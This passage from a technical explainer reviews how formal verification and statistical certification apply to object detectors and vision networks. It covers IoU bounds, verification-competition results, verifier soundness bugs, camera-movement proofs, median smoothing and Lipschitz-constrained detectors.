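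| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the true box | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Area of the predicted box | 36 × 36 = 1,296 | 44 × 44 = 1,936 |
| Area of the intersection | 36 × 36 = 1,296 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| Area of the union | 1,600 + 1,296 − 1,600 = 1,296 | 1,600 + 1,936 − 1,296 = 2,240 |

The guaranteed IoU is the smallest intersection divided by the largest union, 1,296/2,240, or about 0.58. This calculation makes a mistake similar to the one in the toy network, because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The smallest intersection requires a predicted box that has shrunk on all sides, while the largest union requires one that has grown. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1,600/1,296, or about 1.23, although no IoU can exceed 1.

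The second method uses a fact about IoU that Cohen and colleagues derive from its partial derivatives. If one coordinate moves away from its true value while the other three stay fixed at any values, IoU falls. The lowest IoU therefore occurs at a box with every coordinate at one end of its range, and there are only 16 such boxes. In the example, the worst is the box that has shrunk on all sides, with an IoU of 1,296/1,600 = 0.81. The box that has grown on all sides reaches 0.83, and one that has shifted 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically reaches 0.82. From the same coordinate ranges, a verifier can prove that IoU stays at or above 0.6 with the second method but not with the first.

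Cohen and colleagues call the second bound optimal, which is true for the given ranges, but it ignores links between coordinates. If noise can only slide a box and never resize it, the shrunken box never occurs. This hardly matters in the example, where the method guarantees an IoU of 0.81 and a box that only slides keeps at least 0.82. But if the coordinates may move by 10 pixels, the method guarantees only 0.25, while a box that only slides keeps at least 0.39. Appending layers that compute IoU to the network, as in the previous section, can preserve such links but takes much more computing time.

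### Digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on two small convolutional networks that each output one box. The first locates a handwritten digit on a black image of 90 by 90 pixels. The second locates a runway in synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away and scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved that IoU stays at 0.5 or more under pixel noise. CROWN-IBP reduces computation by using plain intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only at the end.

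| Coordinate ranges / IoU bound | Digits, noise 0.0002 | Digits, 0.0004 | Digits, 0.0006 | Runways, 0.0004 | Runways, 0.0006 | Runways, 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP / interval arithmetic | 76.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP / corner check | 100 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN / interval arithmetic | 97.4 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CROWN / corner check | 100 | 66.6 | 7.7 | 97.2 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

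The percentages fit 39 digits and 36 runways, so the paper apparently did not include all 40 images in each set. Plain IBP for the coordinates gave no proofs, whichever IoU bound was used. The coordinate bounds and the IoU bound therefore both have to be tight. On the runways at the lowest noise, improving only the coordinate bounds gives proofs for 25% of images, improving only the IoU bound gives 8%, and improving both gives 97%. The corner check takes longer than interval arithmetic, but its time is negligible compared with CROWN's.

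The largest noise level in the table is only about a fifth of one step between 8-bit pixel values. The method tolerates larger changes in brightness, where every pixel shifts by the same amount. At a shift of 0.008, about two steps, it still proved that the detection survives for 67% of the runway images with the corner check and 11% with interval arithmetic.

Failures clustered where the aircraft was far from the runway. In one approach sequence with a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 at a distance, as expected, because small boxes lose IoU more quickly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network is unstable at that range. This slightly overstates the result, because a low guarantee may also come from loose bounds, and bound propagation cannot produce an image on which the IoU actually falls that low. They do not specify the distance at which a landing system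 needs a stable detection, or the IoU it needs there.

A runway detector is usually only the first stage of a system that estimates the aircraft's position. A second network finds the runway's corners inside the detected box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with a published verification of such a network by taking the smaller of the two noise levels. Their detector tolerated white noise of 0.0002 on all images, but the second network tolerated only 0.00000001, so the rule gives 0.00000001 for the pair. They call this combination naive. Noise can move the box and change the crop that the second network receives, so the proof for that network would have to cover every crop the detector can produce.

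### A classifier for objects on the runway

Verifiers can prove robustness to much more noise when the network only has to classify an object that has already been located. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus prototype that classifies 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies 85.3% of the test images correctly. They used the complete verifier Marabou, allowing over six hours per query and 80 hours per image.

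They report noise and brightness results for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within that limit:

| Disturbance | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Noise of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel, over 60 times the highest level in the runway detector's table. Because a larger disturbance includes all smaller ones, a proof at one noise level also holds at every lower level, and a counterexample also applies at every higher level. Reusing results this way avoided about 60% of the queries.

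The study describes the classifier's lower sensitivity to brightness than to noise as reassuring, since weather and daylight are hard to predict. This difference follows partly from the definitions. Noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel includes shifting every pixel by the same 0.1, so a network can never be more sensitive to brightness than to noise of the same size. Brightness is also easier to verify because it involves one unknown number, whereas noise on this image involves 1,024. The informative result is the absolute one, that the classifier withstands a brightness change of half the full scale on 87% of the images.

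### A reduced YOLO

The annual verification competition has a benchmark derived from YOLOv2, the second version of the detector described at the start. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels. The output has 845 candidate boxes, 5 for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid. Each box has 25 numbers, so the network outputs 21,125 numbers in total.

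Each of the 72 properties concerns one image and a limited amount of noise. It holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. The published description doesn't state how well that box must fit the object. In 2026 the tools had an average of five minutes per property:

| Tool | YOLO properties proved (of 72) | Counterexamples | Incorrect results, whole regular track |
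|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 0 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 8 | 0 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It completed 8 proofs, while the winner completed 66. The difference gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound and other refinements contribute on a detector.

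The competition report's overview table lists this benchmark with 1 to 308 inputs and 22,000 to 37 million parameters. Those figures can't be right for a single network with 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 inputs. The same input range and 37 million figure appear in the row for an unrelated benchmark on database systems, so somebody probably copied them by mistake. The true number of parameters is unclear.

A deployed detector often works on 640 by 640 pixels, about 150 times as many as the benchmark's 52 by 52, and produces 8,400 candidates. Scaling such a frame down to the benchmark's size would reduce a pedestrian 20 pixels wide to less than 2 pixels. The benchmark shows that verifiers can handle a detector's output format, with hundreds of boxes and an "at least one" requirement, but it provides little evidence about distant objects in real traffic.

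Two other benchmarks help locate the limit of what verifiers can prove. CCTSDB-YOLO uses a network with 100,000 parameters and varies only two input values. Four tools solved all 39 instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, and tools solved all six of its instances by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for noise on anything from a single pixel to the whole image, so parameter count alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds.

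Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. Another benchmark in the same competition used a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel photographs, trained to withstand noise of two steps. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correctly classified and robust. For noise of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Cohen and colleagues plan to try this kind of training on detectors.

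### What non-maximum suppression can undo

None of these proofs includes non-maximum suppression (NMS). The networks for digits and runways output a single box, so they don't need it. Cohen and colleagues leave it to future work. The properties in the YOLO benchmark apply to the raw output, before NMS.

A property that holds for the raw boxes can fail after NMS. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and two candidate boxes have the same size. Candidate A is 10 pixels too far right and scores 0.60, while candidate B is 40 pixels too far right and scores 0.65. A has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box and B has 0.43, so A satisfies the requirement that some pedestrian box has an IoU of at least 0.5. But A and B have an IoU of 0.54 with each other. If the NMS threshold is 0.5, NMS keeps B because it has the higher score and deletes A, so the vehicle receives only B and the requirement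 fails.

NMS is hard to verify because its result depends on the order of the scores, which can change within the input set. Ten overlapping candidates with overlapping score ranges can have up to 3.6 million orders. Each comparison between two boxes also requires an IoU, which involves products of uncertain coordinates.

In two cases, a proof about the raw output also holds for the final output without any analysis of NMS. First, NMS only removes boxes, so if no raw box on an empty road reaches the threshold, no final box does either. Second, if a well-placed box always scores at least 0.62 and every box of its class that might overlap it too much always scores below 0.60, NMS keeps the well-placed box for every image in the set. A verifier can check this with the ranges it already has. But detectors often produce several near-identical candidates for one object, and then there may be no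 box that always outscores the others.

YOLO26 does not use NMS by default, which removes this obstacle but not the problem of size. Statistical methods can easily include NMS because they only have to run the detector.

### How far can "proved" be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. In the competition, a tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Nobody found a counterexample to any property in the YOLO benchmark, so the results don't show whether the proofs are correct, and a program that always answered "proved" would have scored 72 out of 72.

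On the benchmark for vision transformers, another type of image classifier, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have been better on this benchmark, or it may have been unsound. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the properties for which they could find counterexamples.

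For this reason, the competition also includes problems with answers known in advance or with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The best-known tools made mistakes on these problems. On SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems with hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT returned 8 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN returned one. SuperSimple returned 14 on the networks that encode 3-SAT. Incorrect results include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the totals overstate the number of false proofs. Another tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, many of which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

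Some errors come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can affect a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Rounding errors inside a network are usually far smaller, but near a threshold they can invalidate a proof or, as in the previous section's example, make one program accept a counterexample that another rejects.

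Before 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. A property can hold on the exact input set and fail on a slightly larger one, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Under the new rules the image must lie exactly within the input set, and only the output has a tolerance. The judges' own run of the network also has rounding errors, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, so the verdict in borderline cases depends on the software version the judges chose.

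A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that its results hold for rounded arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues record that PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition. In 2026 its developers restricted the claim to CPUs but chose a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all 50 of PyRAT's YOLO proofs.

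Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a published program that certifies classifiers by a different method. The program computes a limit on how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the image changes. If the winning class leads by 5 points and the difference changes by at most 3 points per unit of distance, changing the image by 1.58 units can reduce the lead by at most 4.74 points, so the winning class stays the same.

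Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem in this program. To exploit one bug, they took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58 units. For 8,682 of these images, they found a change within that limit that altered the classifier's answer. The other bug made the program certify any output in which all classes had equal scores, even though the slightest change can alter the answer in such cases.

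They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which a program verifier checks that code meets its specification, and calculated with exact fractions. They acknowledge that some rounding issues remain outside the certifier. The replacement handles only networks made of fully connected ReLU layers, which excludes the convolutional networks in most detectors. Extending this approach to a tool like α,β-CROWN would take a lot of work, because proving code correct takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it. Verifiers' code is also changing quickly. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no incorrect results, was built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

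An easier safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof and to check that proof with a small, separate program. For the toy network, the proof would consist of the split at s = 1 and a linear bound for each part. Finding a good split or slope can take a long search, but checking one takes only a few multiplications, which the checker can do in exact fractions. Only the checker would then have to be free of bugs. The drawback is that branch-and-bound proofs are long, because they have to list every part into which the verifier divided the input set. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

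## Can proofs cover camera movement and changes of viewpoint?

Most of the proofs in the previous section let every pixel vary independently. Sensor noise behaves roughly like that, but when a vehicle moves, the pixels in its camera image change together. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 values, whereas six numbers describe the camera's pose, three for position and three for orientation. If only one of the six varies, the possible images form a curve in a space of 600,000 dimensions.

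### A curve inside a box

Suppose a white post, one pixel wide, stands against a black background. As the camera turns, the post slides t pixels to the right, from pixel A towards its neighbour B. For t between 0 and 1, A has brightness 1 − t and B has brightness t. A verifier that works with pixel ranges records only that both values lie between 0 and 1. Its input set therefore includes images that the turning camera cannot take, such as one where both pixels are black and the post has vanished, and another where both are white and the post is twice as wide.

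If a network's score for the post is A + B, the score is exactly 1 on every real image. But over the box of pixel ranges, the score runs from 0 to 2, so the verifier cannot prove that it stays above 0.5. If the calculation keeps t, the score becomes (1 − t) + t = 1, and the proof succeeds. In effect, the camera becomes an extra first layer of the network, and bound propagation starts from the camera's pose.

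The competition benchmark MetaRoom uses the box. Its networks classify images of indoor objects into 20 classes, and they have four or six convolutional layers and between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters. Each box comes from projecting a dense 3D scan of a scene into images of 32 by 56 pixels from slightly different camera poses, then recording the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The property to prove is that the network assigns the same class to every image within those ranges.

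Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the camera movements covered. If the focal length equals the image width, which gives a 53-degree field of view, that rotation shifts the picture by about 0.0002 pixels.

### Bounding each pixel as the camera moves

For flat objects, a formula gives every pixel as a function of the camera's pose. Two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can change angles and proportions, as when a square sign seen from the side looks like a trapezium. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the standard expression

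H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

where K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is its rotation, t its change of position, n the direction the plane faces and d the distance to the plane. Only the ratio t/d matters, so moving one metre relative to a sign 100 metres away has the same effect as moving one centimetre relative to a sign one metre away.

If the camera only turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u shows what was previously in column

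u₀ = c + f × (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels and c the centre column. At the centre this simplifies to c + f tan ψ. With a focal length of 500 pixels, one degree moves the picture by 8.7 pixels and five degrees by 44. As u₀ usually falls between two columns, the pixel's new value is a weighted average of its neighbours in the original photograph.

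Plotted against the angle, a pixel's brightness can rise and fall several times as edges pass over it. A verifier needs straight lines that stay below and above this curve. The method finds a lower line in three steps:

1. It samples the curve at several angles and fits a line close beneath the samples. Between the samples, the line may still cross the curve.
2. It bounds the largest possible crossing with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose that the line exceeds the curve by 0 at one end of a 0.1-degree interval and by 0.01 at the other, and that this excess changes by at most 0.4 per degree. Inside the interval it is then at most (0 + 0.01)/2 + 0.4 × 0.1/2 = 0.025. Sampling more points gives a smaller bound.
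3. It lowers the line by that amount, which makes the bound sound.

Durand and colleagues derive the Lipschitz constants from the formula for u₀. The formula is undefined where its denominator is zero, but in their tests this happened only at angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they verified. They use two line segments for each bound because a single line fits a strongly bent curve badly. On 32-by-32-pixel photographs rotated by up to 5 degrees, their method took 99 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 910 for the earlier method it builds on. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a 640-by-640 image would take 11 hours.

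### What the homography proofs covered

The networks were classifiers for digits, small photographs and traffic signs, all from the verification competition. The competition's traffic-sign networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The property to prove was that the network predicts the correct class throughout the movement. The table gives the percentage of images, out of 100 per dataset, for which the verifier proved this.

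| Movement | Range | Digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For digits, the share fell from 76% for a yaw of up to one degree to 25% for up to five degrees and 0% for up to ten. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible and had not been trained for robustness. They proved for 16% of test images that its output stays the same when the camera moves by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when the camera rotates by up to one degree.

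They read the low figures as evidence that the networks are vulnerable to camera movement. But a proof can also fail because the bounds are loose, as with the runway detector in the previous section. Here the line segments still include some images that no camera could take. On the traffic signs, 178 queries also timed out.

A camera that turns to the right also sees things that were outside the original photograph, so the method has to fill in a strip at the edge of the picture. The tests used either black or a mirrored copy of the picture, neither of which is what the camera would really see. At a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of the small photographs passed with black filling and 42% with mirrored filling.

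The method also assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing moves in front of the plane as the viewpoint changes. But if the camera turns without changing position, near and distant objects don't shift relative to each other, so the formula is exact for any scene, flat or not. A proof could therefore cover the small rotations of a camera on a bumpy street, except near the edges of the picture.

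Extending these proofs to a detector would require a different property, because the true box moves with the picture. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels turns by five degrees, a detector that perfectly follows a 100-pixel-wide sign ends up with a box 44 pixels from where it started, and that box has an IoU of only 0.39 with the original. This correct detection would fail a requirement of 0.5 IoU with the original label. The label therefore has to move with the camera, and for a flat sign the homography gives its new corners.

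Lidar avoids some of these problems because it measures points in space rather than brightness on a grid. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) proved the robustness of PointNet, a network that classifies objects from such points, to rotations of up to ±5° about two axes and ±3° about three. The range is smaller for three axes because the verifier must split the input set into parts, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of axes. These proofs rotate the points already recorded, whereas a real sensor moving around the object would also record new points on its far side.

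### Keypoints, together or one by one

Some systems estimate an object's pose by locating known points on it, called keypoints. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. For each keypoint, it produces a map whose highest value marks the keypoint's position. A separate program then calculates the aircraft's pose from the 23 positions.

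Earlier work gave each keypoint its own error limit, which can reject harmless errors. Suppose a system estimates an aircraft's distance from the gap between nose and tail in the image, and tolerates an error of 2 pixels in that gap. Separate limits must allow for nose and tail errors in opposite directions, so each point may be off by only 1 pixel. If both points are off by 2 pixels to the right, the distance estimate is still good because the gap is unchanged, but the separate limits are violated. A joint requirement limits the error in the gap directly, so it accepts this case.

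Luo and Liu derive their joint requirement from the largest acceptable pose error, using a linear approximation. The loosest setting allows errors of 10 degrees about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. They compute a set that contains all maps the network can produce, then use a solver to search it for maps whose highest values violate the requirement. If there are none, the property is proved. If the solver finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains maps the network cannot produce.

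The input set contains all blends of a photograph with one to four altered copies. In one experiment, each copy has an object such as a person or vehicle pasted into it, either beside the aircraft or overlapping it. The table shows the percentage of cases proved, excluding photographs on which the network exceeds the error limit before any alteration.

| Allowed pose error | One copy, object beside aircraft: joint | Same: separate | Four copies, objects overlapping aircraft: joint | Same: separate |
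|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest setting | 99.5 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 31.0 |
| Half of that | 99.0 | 0 | 46.8 | 0 |
| A fifth | 71.6 | 0 | 20.9 | 0 |
| A tenth | 10.3 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

The joint requirement makes more proofs possible. At the strictest setting, the verifier proved 10.3% of the cases in the first column, while 88.7% passed a test on 100 random blends, so the true share of cases that meet the requirement lies between those figures. Only 97 of the 200 original photographs met the limit at that setting.

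The blends are less realistic than the pasted objects. Halfway between the original and a copy with a person in it, the person is half transparent. If two copies show the person in different places, the set contains images with two faint people but none with one solid person in between. The pasted objects are also small, at most about 5 by 8 pixels after scaling. Blending suits brightness changes better, because blending a darker and a lighter copy gives the real images in between. Luo and Liu tested brightness changes of one and two steps out of 255. None of their input sets contains a camera movement, but a joint requirement on keypoints could be combined with a set that does.

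### From the image back to the pose

When a target's shape is known, the camera poses that could have produced an image can be calculated without a neural network. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for runway markings and a road sign, and proves that the true pose lies in the calculated set. The proof holds for every image that meets the paper's assumptions, from any pose in a large stated range, whereas a local robustness proof covers only images close to one photograph.

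Before the flight, a program divides the range of poses into thousands of small boxes. For each box, it computes a region of the image that contains the target for every pose in the box. This is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every possible outcome. When an image arrives, the program discards each box whose region doesn't cover the target's pixels. It then narrows the remaining boxes using the target's corners, since each corner's position in the image limits which poses are possible.

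In simulated landings with images of 200 by 200 pixels, the calculated set of poses contained the true pose in all 100 trials for each of three runway markings. It also contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a sign for slow-moving vehicles. The real images were taken with an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well.

For the runway number "30", the first step reduced 5,979 boxes to about 42 on average. The final set had 0.16% of the volume of the original range, but the estimate is less precise than this suggests because the range has six dimensions. If the set shrank equally in every dimension, about a third of each would remain (0.34^6 ≈ 0.0016), which is about 100 metres for the distance range of 50 to 350 metres. The average includes distant poses, where many images look alike, and the estimates are tighter close to the runway. Each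 estimate took 2.8 seconds on average, during which an aircraft landing at 130 knots travels almost 190 metres.

The guarantee holds only if the target is visible, its geometry is known, and noise never switches off pixels along its edges. For the real images, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff allowed noise in up to 1% of pixels, a limit they determined empirically. The guarantee would not cover an image with more noise or with an edge hidden by snow, and they name weather as a limitation.

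### Compared with a moving car

A car at 45 mph moves 0.8 metres between frames at 25 frames per second. If it turns 90 degrees in four seconds, it rotates 0.9 degrees per frame.

| | Change of position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Car, from one frame to the next | 0.8 m | 0.9° |
| MetaRoom | 0.00001 m | 0.00025° |
| Homographies, digits | 1 m forwards (50% proved) | 5° yaw (25% proved) |
| Homographies, traffic signs | 1 m forwards (0% proved) | 5° yaw (0% proved) |
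| Homographies, runway visibility | 0.1 m (16% proved) | 1° (1% proved) |

Proofs about neighbouring frames could together cover every camera position along the car's path if the range proved around each recorded frame reached the next one. With MetaRoom's range of 0.00001 metres in either direction, this would take 40,000 proofs for each frame of driving. The homography ranges are long enough, but most proofs at that length failed, and they succeeded more often on digits than on any of the objects a car needs to recognise. The distances in metres are only a rough guide, because the effect of a camera movement depends on how far away the object is.

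The homography experiments in the table varied one parameter at a time, but a braking car moves forwards and pitches at once. A verifier that splits each parameter's range into 10 parts must check 100 combinations for two parameters and a million for all six.

### Changes without a formula

Road signs, lane markings and runway markings are flat and have standard shapes, so a few parameters can describe how they look from a new position. The obstacle to proofs about these objects is now mostly the size and limited robustness of the networks. Pedestrians and most other road users aren't flat and don't have standard shapes, so the difficulty is describing the set of images a proof must cover.

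Moving the camera to a new position reveals surfaces that the photograph doesn't show, such as the far side of a pedestrian or the pavement behind a parked van. MetaRoom addresses this with a dense scan of each scene, but the proof then applies only to the rooms and objects scanned. It doesn't cover a person who was absent from the scan, because no parameter represents them.

Weather usually has too many parameters to describe directly in a proof. An even haze roughly fades the picture towards grey, so blends of a photograph with a grey image might describe it. Describing rain or snow would require a position and size for every drop or flake, and their effects on the road surface and the lens. A generative model can stand in for the camera and produce such images from a few numbers, but the proof then covers only the images the model can generate.

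A program can check every case of occlusion by a known object if only the object's position varies. For example, pasting one cut-out figure at every position in a 64-by-64-pixel image gives 4,096 images to check. Varying the figure's size, posture or clothing multiplies that number, and no finite list of cut-outs includes everything that might stand between a camera and a pedestrian.

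## What guarantees exist for full-size detectors?

Exact verifiers have so far worked only on detectors much smaller than those in vehicles. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a practical YOLO network that takes 640 by 640 pixel colour images. Most methods that reach this size run the complete detector, including non-maximum suppression (NMS), on many inputs and draw statistical conclusions from its output, without analysing the network's internal computations.

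### The median over noisy copies

In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues presented what they believed was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, builds a new detector around an existing one. The new detector makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and runs the original detector on all of them. It then reports the median of each output number, such as the position of a box's left edge.

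The guarantee covers every change to the image up to a given L2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Chiang and colleagues chose a maximum length of 0.36 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.36 allows about 8,400 of the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image to change by one 8-bit step. Changing every value by one step would produce a length of 4.3.

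Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of 0.36 is only 1.44 standard deviations of the noise, so the old and new clouds overlap. Any outcome that occurs for half of the copies around the changed image must therefore occur for at least 7.5% and at most 92.5% of the copies around the original:

Φ(−0.36 / 0.25) = Φ(−1.44) ≈ 0.075

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The median for the changed image thus lies between the 7.5th and the 92.5th percentile of the values for the original image.

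Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 copies put a left edge between pixels 315 and 325, with 50 copies on either side. Chiang and colleagues use slightly more extreme percentiles to allow for sampling error, here roughly the 100th smallest and 100th largest values. Both lie between 315 and 325, so no permitted change can move the median edge out of that range. Taking the mean would give a much weaker bound, because that bound depends only on the mean and the range of possible values. For a mean of 320 in an image 640 pixels wide, the edge could be anywhere from 48 to 592, however closely the copies agree.

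The median left edge of "box 1" is meaningful only if box 1 is the same object in every copy. Suppose a photograph contains a car, and noise makes the detector also report a dog in 40% of the copies. If the dog comes first in the list, box 1 is the dog in those copies and the car in the rest, so the percentiles span both. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes by position and bin them by class and by which cell of a 3 by 3 grid contains their centre. The dog then has its own list and no longer displaces the car. They treat the class as another output number and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. For the position, they compute the lowest possible IoU from 16 extreme boxes, a check that Cohen and colleagues later combined with bound propagation.

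They tested the method with YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images, requiring an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 48.7 | none |
| Smoothed, no bins, boxes sorted by score | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, bins for class and location, boxes sorted by position | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| The same, without noise removal | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Every smoothed version except the last uses a separate network to remove most of the noise from each copy before YOLOv3 processes it. Certified average precision is a lower limit on the detector's average precision under the worst permitted change to each image. It is a strict measure because it counts as a detection every box that some permitted change might produce.

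The best smoothed detector lost a third of its accuracy on unmodified images and could guarantee very little of the rest. It may be more robust than its certified guarantees show, because an attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, but the attack took just 20 steps and estimated each from five noisy samples, so a stronger one might have done more damage. The method is also too slow for driving, since processing 25 frames per second would require running the detector 50,000 times per second.

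### Limiting how fast the output can change

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) modify SSD, a detector that, like YOLO, processes the image in a single pass. They rebuild most of its layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means these layers never increase the distance between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a chain of these layers also has a constant of at most 1. One pooling layer that they left unchanged has a constant of 3.

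A convolution's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Lébé and colleagues limit it by keeping all the layer's stretch factors close to 1. Scaling down the weights would also limit the constant, but the layer would then shrink most inputs, and a deep network of such layers learns poorly.

A known constant limits how fast one class's score lead over another can shrink as the image changes, so it can be used to certify a candidate's class, as in the classifier certificates that Tobler and colleagues examined. LipSSD does not extend this to the final detection. The layers that compute the box coordinates have no such limit, because it is an open question how well constrained networks can predict continuous values, and NMS is unchanged. A small change to the image could therefore move the box off the pedestrian while its class stays the same. Lébé and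 colleagues state that LipSSD is not a certified detector, and they publish no certificates for its class scores either.

Their evidence comes from attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change of limited size. Some attacks are designed to make objects vanish, and others to create false objects or swap labels. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5, with the range across six attacks (four for LARD). Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes.

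| Dataset | Attack length | Detector | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0–2.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6–52.0 |
| KITTI (driving) | 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9–34.8 |
| KITTI (driving) | 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3–76.4 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6–16.0 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3–47.7 |

On KITTI, LipSSD is 3 points less accurate than SSD but withstands every attack far better. On Pascal VOC, it is 22 points less accurate. A variant with a larger Lipschitz constant recovers some of that accuracy, scoring 65.1 without an attack, but its lowest score under attack is 7.0. The Lipschitz constraint roughly doubles training time but doesn't increase the time needed to process each image.

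Failed attacks do not prove robustness. This matters even more when a detector has been trained on attacked images, the usual defence, because it may have learned to resist only the attacks it has seen. Lébé and colleagues compared SSD and the larger-constant variant after training both this way. Under a relabelling attack that neither had seen, at a length of 5, the variant scored 53.7 and SSD 38.4. SSD did slightly better against the two attacks used in training.

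### Sampling the noise and checking NMS

In an ICLR paper, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leave the detector unchanged. Their check covers one object in one photograph, with random noise of up to one or two brightness steps per pixel. If it succeeds, there is 98% confidence that at least 98% of the noisy images still yield a box of the right class with a sufficient IoU. Researchers call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. It is approximate because up to 2% of the noisy images may fail, and only probable because the sample of noisy images tested may have been unrepresentative.

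The program first runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies and records how far each output number differs from its value on the original photograph, which gives a range for every number. It then generates 5,000 new noisy copies and widens all the ranges by the same factor until they contain every new output too.

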